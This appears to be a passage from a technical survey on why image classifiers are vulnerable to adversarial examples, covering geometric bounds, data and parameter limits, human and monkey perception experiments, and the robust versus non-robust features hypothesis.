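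But images spread evenly over this space would look like static. If each number could take only 99% of its range, the images of a class would fill a region whose volume is at most 0.99 to the power of 150,528, and U would be at least 10⁶⁵⁷. Even with ε = 10, the formula guarantees nothing once U exceeds about 10²⁷⁵. Real photographs are far more restricted than in this example, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours.

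Shafahi and colleagues also showed that having more pixels does not by itself make images easier to attack. If every pixel of an MNIST digit becomes a block of four identical pixels, the ℓ2 change needed to fool every possible classifier doubles, but so does the ℓ2 norm of the image. Tanay and Griffin had found a similar result for a linear classifier on enlarged digits. CIFAR-10 photographs, with 3,072 numbers each, were much easier to attack than MNIST digits enlarged to 3,136. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs, which gives them a lower U.

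Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, used a more realistic description of images. They assumed that a generator turns d random numbers, drawn from a normal distribution, into an image, and that changing the random numbers by a distance of 1 changes the image by at most L. With no class larger than half the data, a change of length η is enough to alter the label of at least this share of images, whatever the classifier:

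1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2)

For η = 2L, this is 83%. If the images are scaled to a typical length of √d, the change is 2% of that length when L = 1 and d = 10,000.

They also proved that two accurate classifiers must share many of these vulnerabilities. If the classifiers disagree on 2% of images, then for at least 79% of images, some single change of length 2L alters both labels. This makes it less surprising that adversarial examples can transfer, but the theorem only shows that a shared change exists, not that a change made to fool one network will also fool the other.

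The last two results count any nearby image that gets a different label, even if the image does belong to another class. They therefore also apply to a perfect classifier, in which case people would not consider the nearby images adversarial examples. The results of Gilmer and colleagues and of Mahloujifar and colleagues concern genuine errors, but they assume that the classifier already makes some.

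*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses similar geometry to prove that convolutional ReLU networks of any fixed depth with random weights have adversarial examples, however wide they are. Like the earlier proofs by Bartlett and colleagues, this one covers only untrained networks.

### The link with random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues connected this geometry to real networks more directly in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019). If the decision boundary near an image is flat, its exact distance from the image is given by the radius formula from randomised smoothing, σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the share of noisy copies that the network classifies correctly. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the boundary about 0.23 away. This distance doesn't depend on the number of dimensions,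 n, but the length of the noise is σ√n, or about 39 for a photograph of 150,528 numbers. So a network that classifies 99% of these noisy copies correctly has an error about 170 times closer to the image than the copies are.

The researchers tested the formula on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they measured how much noise it took to cause errors 1% of the time, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. Most of the errors they found were close to the predicted distance. In one case, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda image "miniature poodle" when the noise had σ = 0.08. The formula predicts that the nearest image with that label is at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189.

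If adversarial examples are just the nearest part of the error region that noise occasionally reaches, then training against either problem should help with the other, and it mostly does. Adversarial training made the CIFAR-10 network more tolerant of noise, and training on noisy images made networks somewhat harder to attack. Several failed defences that only hid the gradient did not improve accuracy under noise, so a noise test could have exposed them. One exception was the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which became more robust to small changes but not to noise. Ford and colleagues attribute this to its decision boundary, which isn't close to flat.

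This account covers several of the facts that need explaining: nearly every image has an adversarial example, the change is tiny, and random noise of the same size does almost nothing. It also doesn't require the decision boundary to have a bizarre shape. But it doesn't explain why networks make errors on noisy images that people can still recognise. The proof that assumes nothing about the boundary is also about noisy images, half of which must lie within the predicted distance of an error. The evidence for the original images comes from the experiments.

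### How much of the problem geometry explains

The general bounds would be alarming if real images were highly concentrated. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured this by searching for a set of images as large as the set a real classifier gets wrong, but which an attacker could move as few other images as possible into within a given budget. They drew boxes around dense clusters of similar images and counted everything outside the boxes as an error.

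| Images and ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary errors, best set found | Errors under attack, best set found | Ordinary errors, adversarially trained network | Errors under attack, adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.35% | 8.28% | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 14.22% | 29.21% | 12.70% | 52.96% |

On MNIST, the network was already close to the best set found. On CIFAR-10, concentration could account for at most slightly more than half of the errors under attack, and possibly much less, since a better search might find a better set.

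In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) improved the search by replacing the boxes used earlier with flat boundaries. Their estimate of the robust accuracy that concentration allows on CIFAR-10 rose from about 82% to above 93%, while the best network on RobustBench in July 2026 reached 75%. They conclude that concentration is not the main cause of adversarial examples. This comparison may understate the role of geometry, because the set of errors that allows the highest robust accuracy might be one that no classifier would plausibly make. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) required the errors to fall mostly on images whose labels people disagree about, as real classifiers' errors tend to, and this lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy in every setting.

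The theoretical limits calculated by Fawzi and colleagues leave even more room for improvement. They found that for a quarter of CIFAR-10 images, there must be a perturbation of at most 10% of the image's length that changes the label. The corresponding perturbation was 0.02% on a standard network, 500 times smaller than the limit, and 0.2% on an adversarially trained one.

Human vision is the other difficulty for the explanation from geometry. People make some errors on photographs and see in as many dimensions, yet small changes seldom seem to fool them. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018), by Bubeck and colleagues, treats this as evidence against the claim that no robust classifier exists. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, concludes that high-dimensional geometry alone is probably not enough to explain adversarial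 examples in practice. That seems right. Geometry shows how a small number of errors can leave almost every input vulnerable to small changes, but the measurements suggest that networks' errors are also unusually badly placed.

### Too little data

Perhaps robust classifiers exist but the usual datasets are too small for training to find them. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) reported in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 produced a network that withstood attacks on nearly all its training images but on only 47% of test images. The same kind of network hardly overfits in ordinary training.

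They studied the problem with a model simple enough to solve. The label y is 1 or −1, and each input is

x = yθ + σ · (Gaussian noise)

where θ is an unknown list of d numbers with length √d. A classifier has to estimate θ. If σ is below a certain multiple of the fourth root of d, a single labelled example is enough for an error rate of 1%. Withstanding ℓ∞ changes of size ε takes about ε²√d examples, up to a logarithmic factor. With fewer than that, every learning method does little better than guessing when under attack.

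To see where the difference comes from, suppose that d = 150,528, every number in θ is 1 or −1, and σ = 5. If one example serves as the list of weights, its noise is much larger than its signal, but the noise mostly cancels when the classifier adds everything up. The score averages 1 per input number in the right direction, with very little variation overall. However, an attacker can line up each change with the corresponding weight, noise included. With ε = 0.5, this lowers the score by about 2 per input number and reverses the answer. Averaging ten examples shrinks the noise in the weights, so the same attack lowers the score by only 0.75 per input number, too little to reverse the answer.

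This model reproduces most of the known facts about adversarial examples. The classifier is linear and accurate, random noise barely affects it, and small coordinated changes make it misclassify. In the proof that more data is necessary, one perturbation per class is enough to make the classifier fail, so the examples also transfer.

Schmidt and colleagues also found a reason why MNIST is easier. If each input number is originally either 1 or −1, a classifier can round altered numbers back to 1 or −1, which removes any change smaller than 1. Robust learning then needs no more data than ordinary learning. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and adding a rounding step made an MNIST network almost as robust to changes of up to 0.1 as the best networks then available.

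The extra examples don't all need labels. In the Gaussian model, unlabelled inputs form two clouds on opposite sides of the origin, and the line joining the clouds gives θ except for its sign. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proved that one labelled example is sufficient, given enough unlabelled ones. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) trained an ordinary classifier, used it to label the unlabelled inputs, and then trained a robust classifier on all the data. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) found that unlabelled examples are as useful as labelled ones in this model, up to a constant factor.

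Later researchers trained on generated images instead. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Contrastive Guided Diffusion Process* (2022) reports robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 56.18% with 50,000 generated images, 58.62% with 200,000 and 59.74% with a million. Bartoldson and colleagues reached much higher robust accuracy with the same approach, but their formulas predicted a ceiling. These gains are a little odd if the problem is a lack of information, because a generator trained only on the original images can't add information about the classes. Part of the benefit must come from making the same information easier to learn.

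More data doesn't eliminate adversarial examples under ordinary training. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) studied an artificial visual task for which they could approximate training on unlimited data. The remaining errors on ordinary test images were mostly hard cases near the true boundary between the classes, but adversarial examples were still almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. The theoretical gap in data requirements is also modest. Bubeck and colleagues point out that robust learning in the Gaussian model needs at most about √d times as many examples as ordinary learning, a factor of 55 for CIFAR-10.

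### Too little computation

Bubeck and colleagues proposed a different obstacle, computing time. Finding a robust classifier could take impossibly long, even if one exists and the training data contain enough information to identify it. They proved that for a broad range of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples are enough to identify one with unlimited computing time.

They then constructed a task in which the obstacle is computing time. A simple linear classifier can learn the task quickly, but not robustly. A classifier that withstands large changes exists, but no efficient algorithm in a broad class that learns only from averages over the data can find one that withstands even small changes. One can picture each input as carrying its label twice, once in a faint signal that is easy to learn and easy for an attacker to reverse, and again in a strong signal hidden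 in a pattern that would take exponentially long to find. Training would naturally produce a classifier that relies on the faint signal.

This proposal fits the fact that people cope with such changes, since evolution and years of experience may have done the computation that a few days of training can't. It could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, since different models would all learn the same easy signal. However, the task is artificial, and nobody has shown that recognising photographs is hard in this way. Adversarial training also finds moderately robust classifiers in a reasonable time, so the difficulty can't be absolute.

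### Too few parameters

Mądry and colleagues had found that small networks could learn digits but not learn them robustly. In 2021 Bubeck and Sellke proved a "law of robustness" that gives a possible reason. It concerns the Lipschitz constant of a model, which is the most that its output can change per unit of change in the input. Smooth models have a low one. As *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) states the result, a model with p parameters that fits n noisy examples with d numbers each must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about

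√(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors and a factor for the noise. Simply fitting the examples takes around n parameters, while fitting them smoothly takes around n·d. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, n·d is about 154 million. For ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs at the usual size, it is almost 200 billion.

The reasoning, leaving out constants and logarithms, combines concentration with counting:

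1. On concentrated data, a function with Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant. The chance that it departs noticeably from its average on a random input is about exp(−d/L²).
2. To fit the random noise in the labels, the function has to depart from its average in the right direction on many of the n examples. The chance of this is about exp(−nd/L²).
3. A model with p parameters can represent about exp(p) noticeably different functions.
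4. For any of them to fit the noise, p must therefore be at least about nd/L², which gives the formula.

Each step needs an assumption. The labels must contain noise, and the model must fit the examples more closely than the noise justifies, so the law doesn't apply to a network that stops training earlier. The parameters must not be extremely large, since Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with unlimited weights that break the law. The data must also satisfy isoperimetry, the kind of concentration used in step 1. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains that this condition makes the bound useful for fairly smooth functions in high dimensions.

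Theorists have since relaxed several of these assumptions. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* proves the law, up to a logarithmic factor, for two-layer ReLU networks with weights of any size. Fitting the data smoothly with such a network therefore takes about one unit per training example. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) shows that a weaker form of concentration is enough under certain conditions. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes extensions to common classification losses and extensions that don't assume isoperimetry. One extension without isoperimetry gives a bound of order n^(1/d) for general data, which is about 1.004 for CIFAR-10 and so puts practically no limit on smoothness.

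Real images probably satisfy isoperimetry only loosely. Gilmer and colleagues found that MNIST digits vary mostly along a few directions, which suggests using a value of d well below the number of pixels. Under the law, having enough parameters is necessary for a smooth model but doesn't guarantee one, and very large networks remain easy to fool after ordinary training. The law implies that a model with too few parameters must be steep somewhere, but not that it is steep near almost every image. It also doesn't address why adversarial examples transfer between models.

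### A boundary that clings to the images

Like Tanay and Griffin, Shamir and Melamed (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, picture real images as a thin sheet, but they describe the decision boundary as lying almost flat against the sheet instead of cutting across it at a tilt. In their account, training first moves the boundary close to the whole sheet, then more slowly forms shallow dimples in the boundary that put each training image on the correct side.

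Suppose cats and dogs are at least 10 apart along the sheet, and the boundary passes 0.1 above the cats and 0.1 below the dogs. Turning a cat into a dog while staying on the sheet takes a change of at least 10, and the result looks like a dog. Moving the cat just over 0.1 straight up off the sheet changes its label to "dog", but the picture still looks like a cat with a little noise. This explains why adversarial changes are so small and why they usually look like static instead of the target class. Random noise is mostly harmless because little of it points straight at the boundary.

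Experiments by Kindermans and Staats give the model some support. When they required altered images to stay on the sheet, adversarial errors fell by 90%, and the rest resembled ordinary mistakes on difficult images. Training with Gaussian noise, which in effect thickens the sheet, had a similar result.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that an explanation based only on leaving the sheet can't be complete, because a 2019 study by Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples on it. Gilmer and colleagues also found them on their spheres. The basic picture doesn't explain transfer either. Thousands of directions lead off a sheet with few dimensions, and the picture gives no reason why separately trained networks should bend their boundaries in the same ones.

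*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* traces the weakness to the high dimension of "machine perceptual manifolds", roughly the sets of inputs that a network classifies as a given thing. If the region a network labels "cat" extends in nearly every direction, a small change to almost any picture will reach it. This also fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that networks can label static and patterns as familiar objects. On this view, a defence would have to shrink these regions to far fewer dimensions, on and off the sheet, not just move the boundary a little further from the training images.

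## Whether people are fooled too, 2018 to 2026

The definition of an adversarial example takes people's answers as correct, which seems to rule out adversarial examples for people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by treating the answer a person gives with plenty of time as correct, and a different answer given in a hurry as a mistake.

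Human vision was a difficulty for the explanation from geometry, since people seldom seem to be fooled. Perhaps nobody had looked hard enough. Experiments on this question can support three quite different claims:

- People pick up some of the same signal that misleads networks.
- Small changes to an image can make people give wrong answers.
- People are as easy to fool as networks are.

The puzzle would disappear only if people were as vulnerable as networks, because there would then be no difference to explain. In the more than 30,000 ratings collected for *SCOOTER*, people easily told authentic images from ones altered by attacks with no norm limit, but a person can notice an alteration without being misled by it.

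### Images shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed's team attacked ten ImageNet networks at once to improve transfer. They gave some of the networks a first layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does, more strongly towards the edges. The changes were 32 brightness levels out of 255, large enough for people to see. Then 38 people saw images for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of random patterns, and pressed a button to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

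Any visible noise might make a briefly seen picture harder to recognise, so as a control the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the image. These upside-down perturbations changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers from two networks not used in the attack, while the upright ones succeeded 57% to 89% of the time.

People made more mistakes with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. The error rate probably rose by between 4 and 9 percentage points, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation, according to *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), whose figures apparently come from the same 38 people. Only 22 of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs did worse with the upright perturbations.

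In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the attack's target more than half the time, which damage to the image can't easily explain. The difference from chance was statistically significant for all three pairs of classes.

However, some of the mistakes may have happened because the perturbations covered parts of the animal that people needed to see, a possibility Veerabadran and colleagues accept. When they gave 50 other people unlimited time to sort cats from dogs, the error rate was 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% with the control.

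The images generally did not fool people who had time to look. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people may be more robust because the brain has feedback connections, which need time to work and which these networks lack. Alternatively, people with time to look may have different weaknesses, which attacks on such networks don't reveal. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Guessing the machine's answer

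In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess which label a network had given an image. They ran eight experiments with 1,800 people, mostly using the patterns and static that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool networks. When people chose between the network's label and a random one, they picked the network's 74% of the time. When they had 48 labels to choose from, 88% of people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

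Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that the 88% is a share of people, not of answers. Someone who guesses at random on 48 images with 48 labels will match the network once on average. The method counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing, along with half of those with exactly one. By that standard, about 45% of blindfolded people would agree with the network. In fact, none of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on even half of the images. The reanalysis gives these averages:

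| What people judged | Average agreement with the network | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns, network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Static, eight images to choose from | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine possible answers | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small noisy patch | 73.5% | 50% |
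| Altered 3D objects | 59.6% | 50% |

Dujmović and colleagues then made the alternatives harder to rule out. One pattern, which a network labelled "volcano", contains a glowing orange curve. People had to choose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which could involve a similar curve. Over ten such patterns, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. With random alternatives, they agreed 49.8% of the time. The researchers also generated their own static, and people did no better than chance on any of it.

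People seem to have mostly used colours and simple shapes to rule out unlikely labels. They still share that signal with the network, but it is a weak one. This doesn't mean that the images fooled anyone. Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. When a network must choose a label from a fixed list, its output can't reflect that difference. They also doubt that anyone would see a gibbon in the altered panda, even when forced to choose.

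### Small changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran's team tested changes of between 2 and 16 brightness levels, closer to the size that fools networks. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like a cat, for example. Often the photograph contained no such thing, so people might have to decide which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. One reason to ask such an odd question is that, as Lepori and Firestone argue in *Can You Hear Me Now?*, people cannot explicitly report much of what they perceive, so a comparison that relies on direct answers can misjudge how much people and machines have in common.

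There were three main experiments, each with nearly 400 people:

- The two images were versions of, for example, a cat, one altered to make networks more confident that it was a cat and the other to make them less confident. People chose the version that networks favoured about 54% of the time.
- One image had a perturbation towards a wrong class, and the other had the same perturbation reversed left to right. People chose the first about 56% of the time.
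- The images had perturbations towards two different wrong classes, such as "cat" and "truck", and the question alternated between the two. People again chose the version that fitted the question about 56% of the time.

People gave different answers about the same pair of images when the question changed from "cat" to "truck". This is good evidence that people pick up some of the signal in very small perturbations. Sharpening or blurring might account for the result with cats, and people might have picked the more distorted image in the experiment with reversed perturbations, but neither explains why the answers changed with the question.

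The effect on people is tiny, however. With changes of 2 brightness levels in the last experiment, people choosing between two nearly identical pictures picked the expected one 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the images did so 85.3% of the time. When people had to say what was in a single altered image, they made few errors even at 16 levels.

In a further experiment, when people chose which perturbations looked more like the target, they strongly preferred those made with a vision transformer to those made with a convolutional network. The transformer's perturbations tended to follow the edges of objects, which may be why people responded to them more.

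### Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

Attacks on adversarially trained networks had much larger effects on people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered photographs using either an ordinary ResNet50 or adversarially trained versions of it. They showed each image for 200 milliseconds and asked 119 people to choose among nine kinds of animal.

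Perturbations from the ordinary network, with an ℓ2 norm of up to 30, hardly changed people's answers. Under the same limit, perturbations from a network trained to withstand changes of up to 3 made about 90% of answers differ from the original class. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, people reported that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% expected from guessing. Varying the display time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference. Elsayed's perturbations had much less effect even though they were larger, with an ℓ2 norm of about 49. Presumably an adversarially trained network has learned to ignore many faint patterns, so an attack on it has to use patterns that people also respond to.

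These results come closest to showing that people can be fooled, but it is debatable whether the answers were mistakes. A norm of 30 corresponds to changing every value in the photograph by about 20 brightness levels. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, cite a demonstration by Tramèr's group that a norm above 20 is enough to change people's answers by pasting in another object. If an attack has in effect drawn a dog over a frog, "dog" is a reasonable answer, and the image fails the third condition in the definition, as did the altered pictures that Bartoldson's team judged invalid. Gaziv's team found that blending in a photograph of the target animal at the same norm had almost no effect, so their perturbations were unusually efficient. But without answers from people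 who had time to look properly, it is hard to say which images had really changed class.

Even under this attack, fooling people took a perturbation about twice as large as the one needed to fool a separately trained network of the same robust kind.

### Recordings from monkeys

Nobody can compute a gradient through a brain, but Guo and colleagues partly got around this by fitting a network to neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that supports object recognition. They used the network's gradients to design perturbations, showed the altered images to the monkey, retrained the network on the recorded responses and tried again the next day. The experiment ran for six days.

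The 21 recording sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in an ordinary ResNet50, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. A perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 2.5 could make a site respond as strongly to its least preferred kind of image as it normally did to its most preferred kind. A norm of 1 still had a measurable effect, although people asked to detect changes of that size were right only 51% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The effect of a norm-1 perturbation grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days as the model improved, so the neurons may be more sensitive than these measurements indicate.

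Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues used similar methods to control neurons more finely in three monkeys (*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, 2025). Nearly imperceptible changes to images raised the activity of a chosen site, with little effect on neighbouring sites. One site that fired between 54 and 294 times a second for ordinary images averaged 514 for the altered ones. The effects were still weaker than the model predicted.

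The choice of network matters here too. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one. Both predicted neurons' responses to natural images almost equally well, but images made with the adversarially trained network controlled the neurons much more precisely. According to *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, models that control neurons poorly tend to make very fine-grained changes, which affect neurons less. Comparable evidence from human brains is lacking. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) tested small perturbations on models fitted to people's brain scans, but noted that their effect on real brain responses was unknown.

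A sensitive neuron doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong answer. Guo and colleagues suggest that either primate vision is less robust than it seems, or the brain corrects such errors at a later stage or by combining signals from many neurons.

### Are people as vulnerable as networks?

The most useful comparison is between the 52% for people and the 85.3% for a network in Veerabadran's experiment. By this test people are far less vulnerable. The attack had no access to either, so access to the network's gradient doesn't explain the gap. The comparison still favours people somewhat, because the tested network had much more in common than people do with the networks used to make the images.

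People might also have weaknesses that no network shares, and ordinary testing could easily miss them. According to Gaziv's team, people's answers withstand random noise with a norm of about 30. Suppose that such noise nevertheless misled someone once in a million looks. If the boundary between that person's answers were flat, the formula that Ford's team used to link noise with adversarial examples would imply that a change with a norm of only about 0.37 could cause an error.

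Searching by trial and error for an image that fools a person would also be impractical. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used a search without gradients that could test 11,000 candidates per image. Their participants took about six seconds per image, so a similar search on one person could take 18 hours, and a person's answers carry less information than a network's probabilities.

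Their search looked for images on which two adversarially trained networks confidently disagreed, with one labelling an image a lion, for example, and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 such images. Other people's majority answer predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time, while the four networks matched between 48.6% and 51.3% of choices. Every choice had to match one of the two networks, so the average had to be about 50%, but a network that classified images as people do could have scored far higher than the others. Seventeen other robust networks that weren't used to make the images agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% between one person and another.

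These images were not small alterations of photographs, so the result is little evidence of how easily people are fooled. But it shows that even adversarially trained networks are imperfect stand-ins for people, and an attack designed on them could miss weaknesses specific to human vision. People may therefore still be as vulnerable as networks, but none of the experiments supports this, and the large difference in how people and networks respond to the same small changes still needs explaining.

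## Explanations from the features a model learns, 2019 to 2026

People and networks may respond so differently to the same small changes because they rely on different patterns in an image. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that photographs contain faint patterns that people can't see but that predict the correct label. Ordinary training favours any pattern that improves accuracy, so a network learns to use the faint ones along with visible ones such as ears and tails. An attacker then only has to reverse the faint patterns to fool the network. A more recent explanation, superposition, attributes the weakness to the way a network stores its features.

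### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as how furry an animal looks. They take two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1, and scale every feature to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is also robust if the correlation survives the worst perturbation δ within the budget:

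E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose y·f(x) averages 0.5 on ordinary images. If an attacker can lower it by at most 0.1, the average stays at 0.4 or more, and the feature is robust. If the attacker can lower it by 0.8, the average falls to −0.3, which points to the wrong class, and the feature is useful but non-robust.

In this framework, a classifier adds up weighted features and predicts the class from the sign of the total. Ordinary training weights features by how useful they are, whether or not they are robust. Adversarial training penalises features that an attacker can reverse.

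### A training set with mostly robust features

Nobody can list all the features in a photograph, let alone delete some of them. Ilyas and colleagues got around this with an adversarially trained network, which presumably relies mostly on robust features. They treated the activations in its last hidden layer, g(x), as the features it uses. For each CIFAR-10 training image x, they did the following:

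1. Record the network's activations g(x).
2. Pick another training image at random, whatever its label.
3. Adjust the pixels of that image by gradient descent until the network's activations for it are close to g(x).
4. Give the result the label of x.

The new image matches x in the features that the robust network uses. Its other features come from a random image, so they say nothing about the label. The researchers then trained an ordinary network on these images, with no adversarial examples. As a control, they built another set in the same way from the activations of a normally trained network. The table gives accuracy on the original test images under ℓ2 attacks:

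| Training | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robust set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images made the network considerably more robust, so the weakness does not come from the training method alone. The network was still much easier to fool than the adversarially trained one. Part of this gap arose because the artificial images differ from real ones. Under attack at ε = 0.25, the network's accuracy was 62.49% on test images made by the same procedure, compared with about 48% on real ones.

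### Learning from "wrong" labels

The other experiment tested whether a network can learn from non-robust features alone. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues chose a new label, altered the image slightly so that a normally trained network gave it that label, and added it to a new training set with the new label. For example, a picture of a dog, altered so that the network classified it as a cat, had the label "cat" in the new set. To a person, the new set looks like the old one with almost all the labels wrong.

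In one version, they chose each new label at random, and in another they gave every class the label of the next class on the list. They trained new networks on both versions and tested them on unaltered images with the correct labels. The alterations had an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's animals into nine broad classes, such as "dog" and "fish".

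| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing gets 10% of CIFAR-10 images right. In the next-class set, the visible content of each picture is paired with the wrong label, so a network that learned only from visible features would get nearly every test image wrong. The correct answers must have come from the perturbations. Whatever the network learned from them must also occur in unaltered photographs, because it helped on the test. This is strong evidence that the perturbations contain real features of the target class. It also counts against Tanay and Griffin's guess that overfitting causes adversarial examples, since patterns peculiar to one training set would not help on new images.

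The network also learned something from the visible features, and gave 16.2% of CIFAR-10 test images the next class's label. The researchers then made a next-class set with an adversarially trained network, whose answers rarely change when images are altered this slightly. A network trained on that set gave only 5.8% of test images the correct label and 65.5% the next class's label.

If separately trained networks learn many of the same non-robust features, a perturbation that reverses those features should fool all of them. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on a next-class set made with a ResNet50. Ordinary adversarial examples made for the ResNet50 most often fooled the designs that had learned most from this set. Shared features would explain why different networks are weak in the same directions, which the geometric explanations did not.

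### When accuracy and robustness conflict

If networks owe some of their accuracy to non-robust features, then adversarial training, which discards these features, should make them less accurate on ordinary images, as it does. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, had already described a simple problem in which this loss is unavoidable. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

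- x₁ equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise
- x₂ to x_{d+1} each equal ηy plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1

Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 is 0.03y plus noise of about 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can shift the average to −0.03y, which makes its sign wrong 99.9% of the time. The same attack barely affects x₁, which is always 1 or −1.

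Tsipras and colleagues proved that if an attacker can change each number by 2η, any classifier with an ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ·p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier that correctly classifies 99% of ordinary inputs can correctly classify at most 19% under attack. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of ordinary inputs, so to err on only 1%, the classifier must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of those cases. After the attack, the strong feature is right and the weak features are wrong in 95% of inputs. The classifier still follows the weak features at least four-fifths of the time, so it is right on at most a fifth of that 95%, or 19%.

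More training data would not help here, unlike in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues. Tsipras and colleagues proved that when η is at least 4/√d, a linear SVM trained in the ordinary way has over 99% accuracy on unmodified inputs but less than 1% under attack. Adversarial training makes the SVM rely on the strong feature, which gives it 95% accuracy in both cases.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack in this model does not always produce proper adversarial examples. If x₁ already indicates the wrong class, reversing the weak features makes all the evidence favour that class, so the correct label has arguably changed. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification, because very similar images from different classes are too rare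 to show up in standard test sets. A classifier could therefore be both accurate and robust.

Ilyas and colleagues accept that possibility, and give an example in which ordinary training picks up a non-robust feature even though a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. So the model of Tsipras and colleagues shows how a conflict between accuracy and robustness can arise, but not that it must arise for photographs.

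### The debate in *Distill*

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper by Ilyas and colleagues, with their replies. The introduction to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, who were both sceptical at first, had independently reproduced the experiment with wrong labels. The disagreement was mostly about what the result meant.

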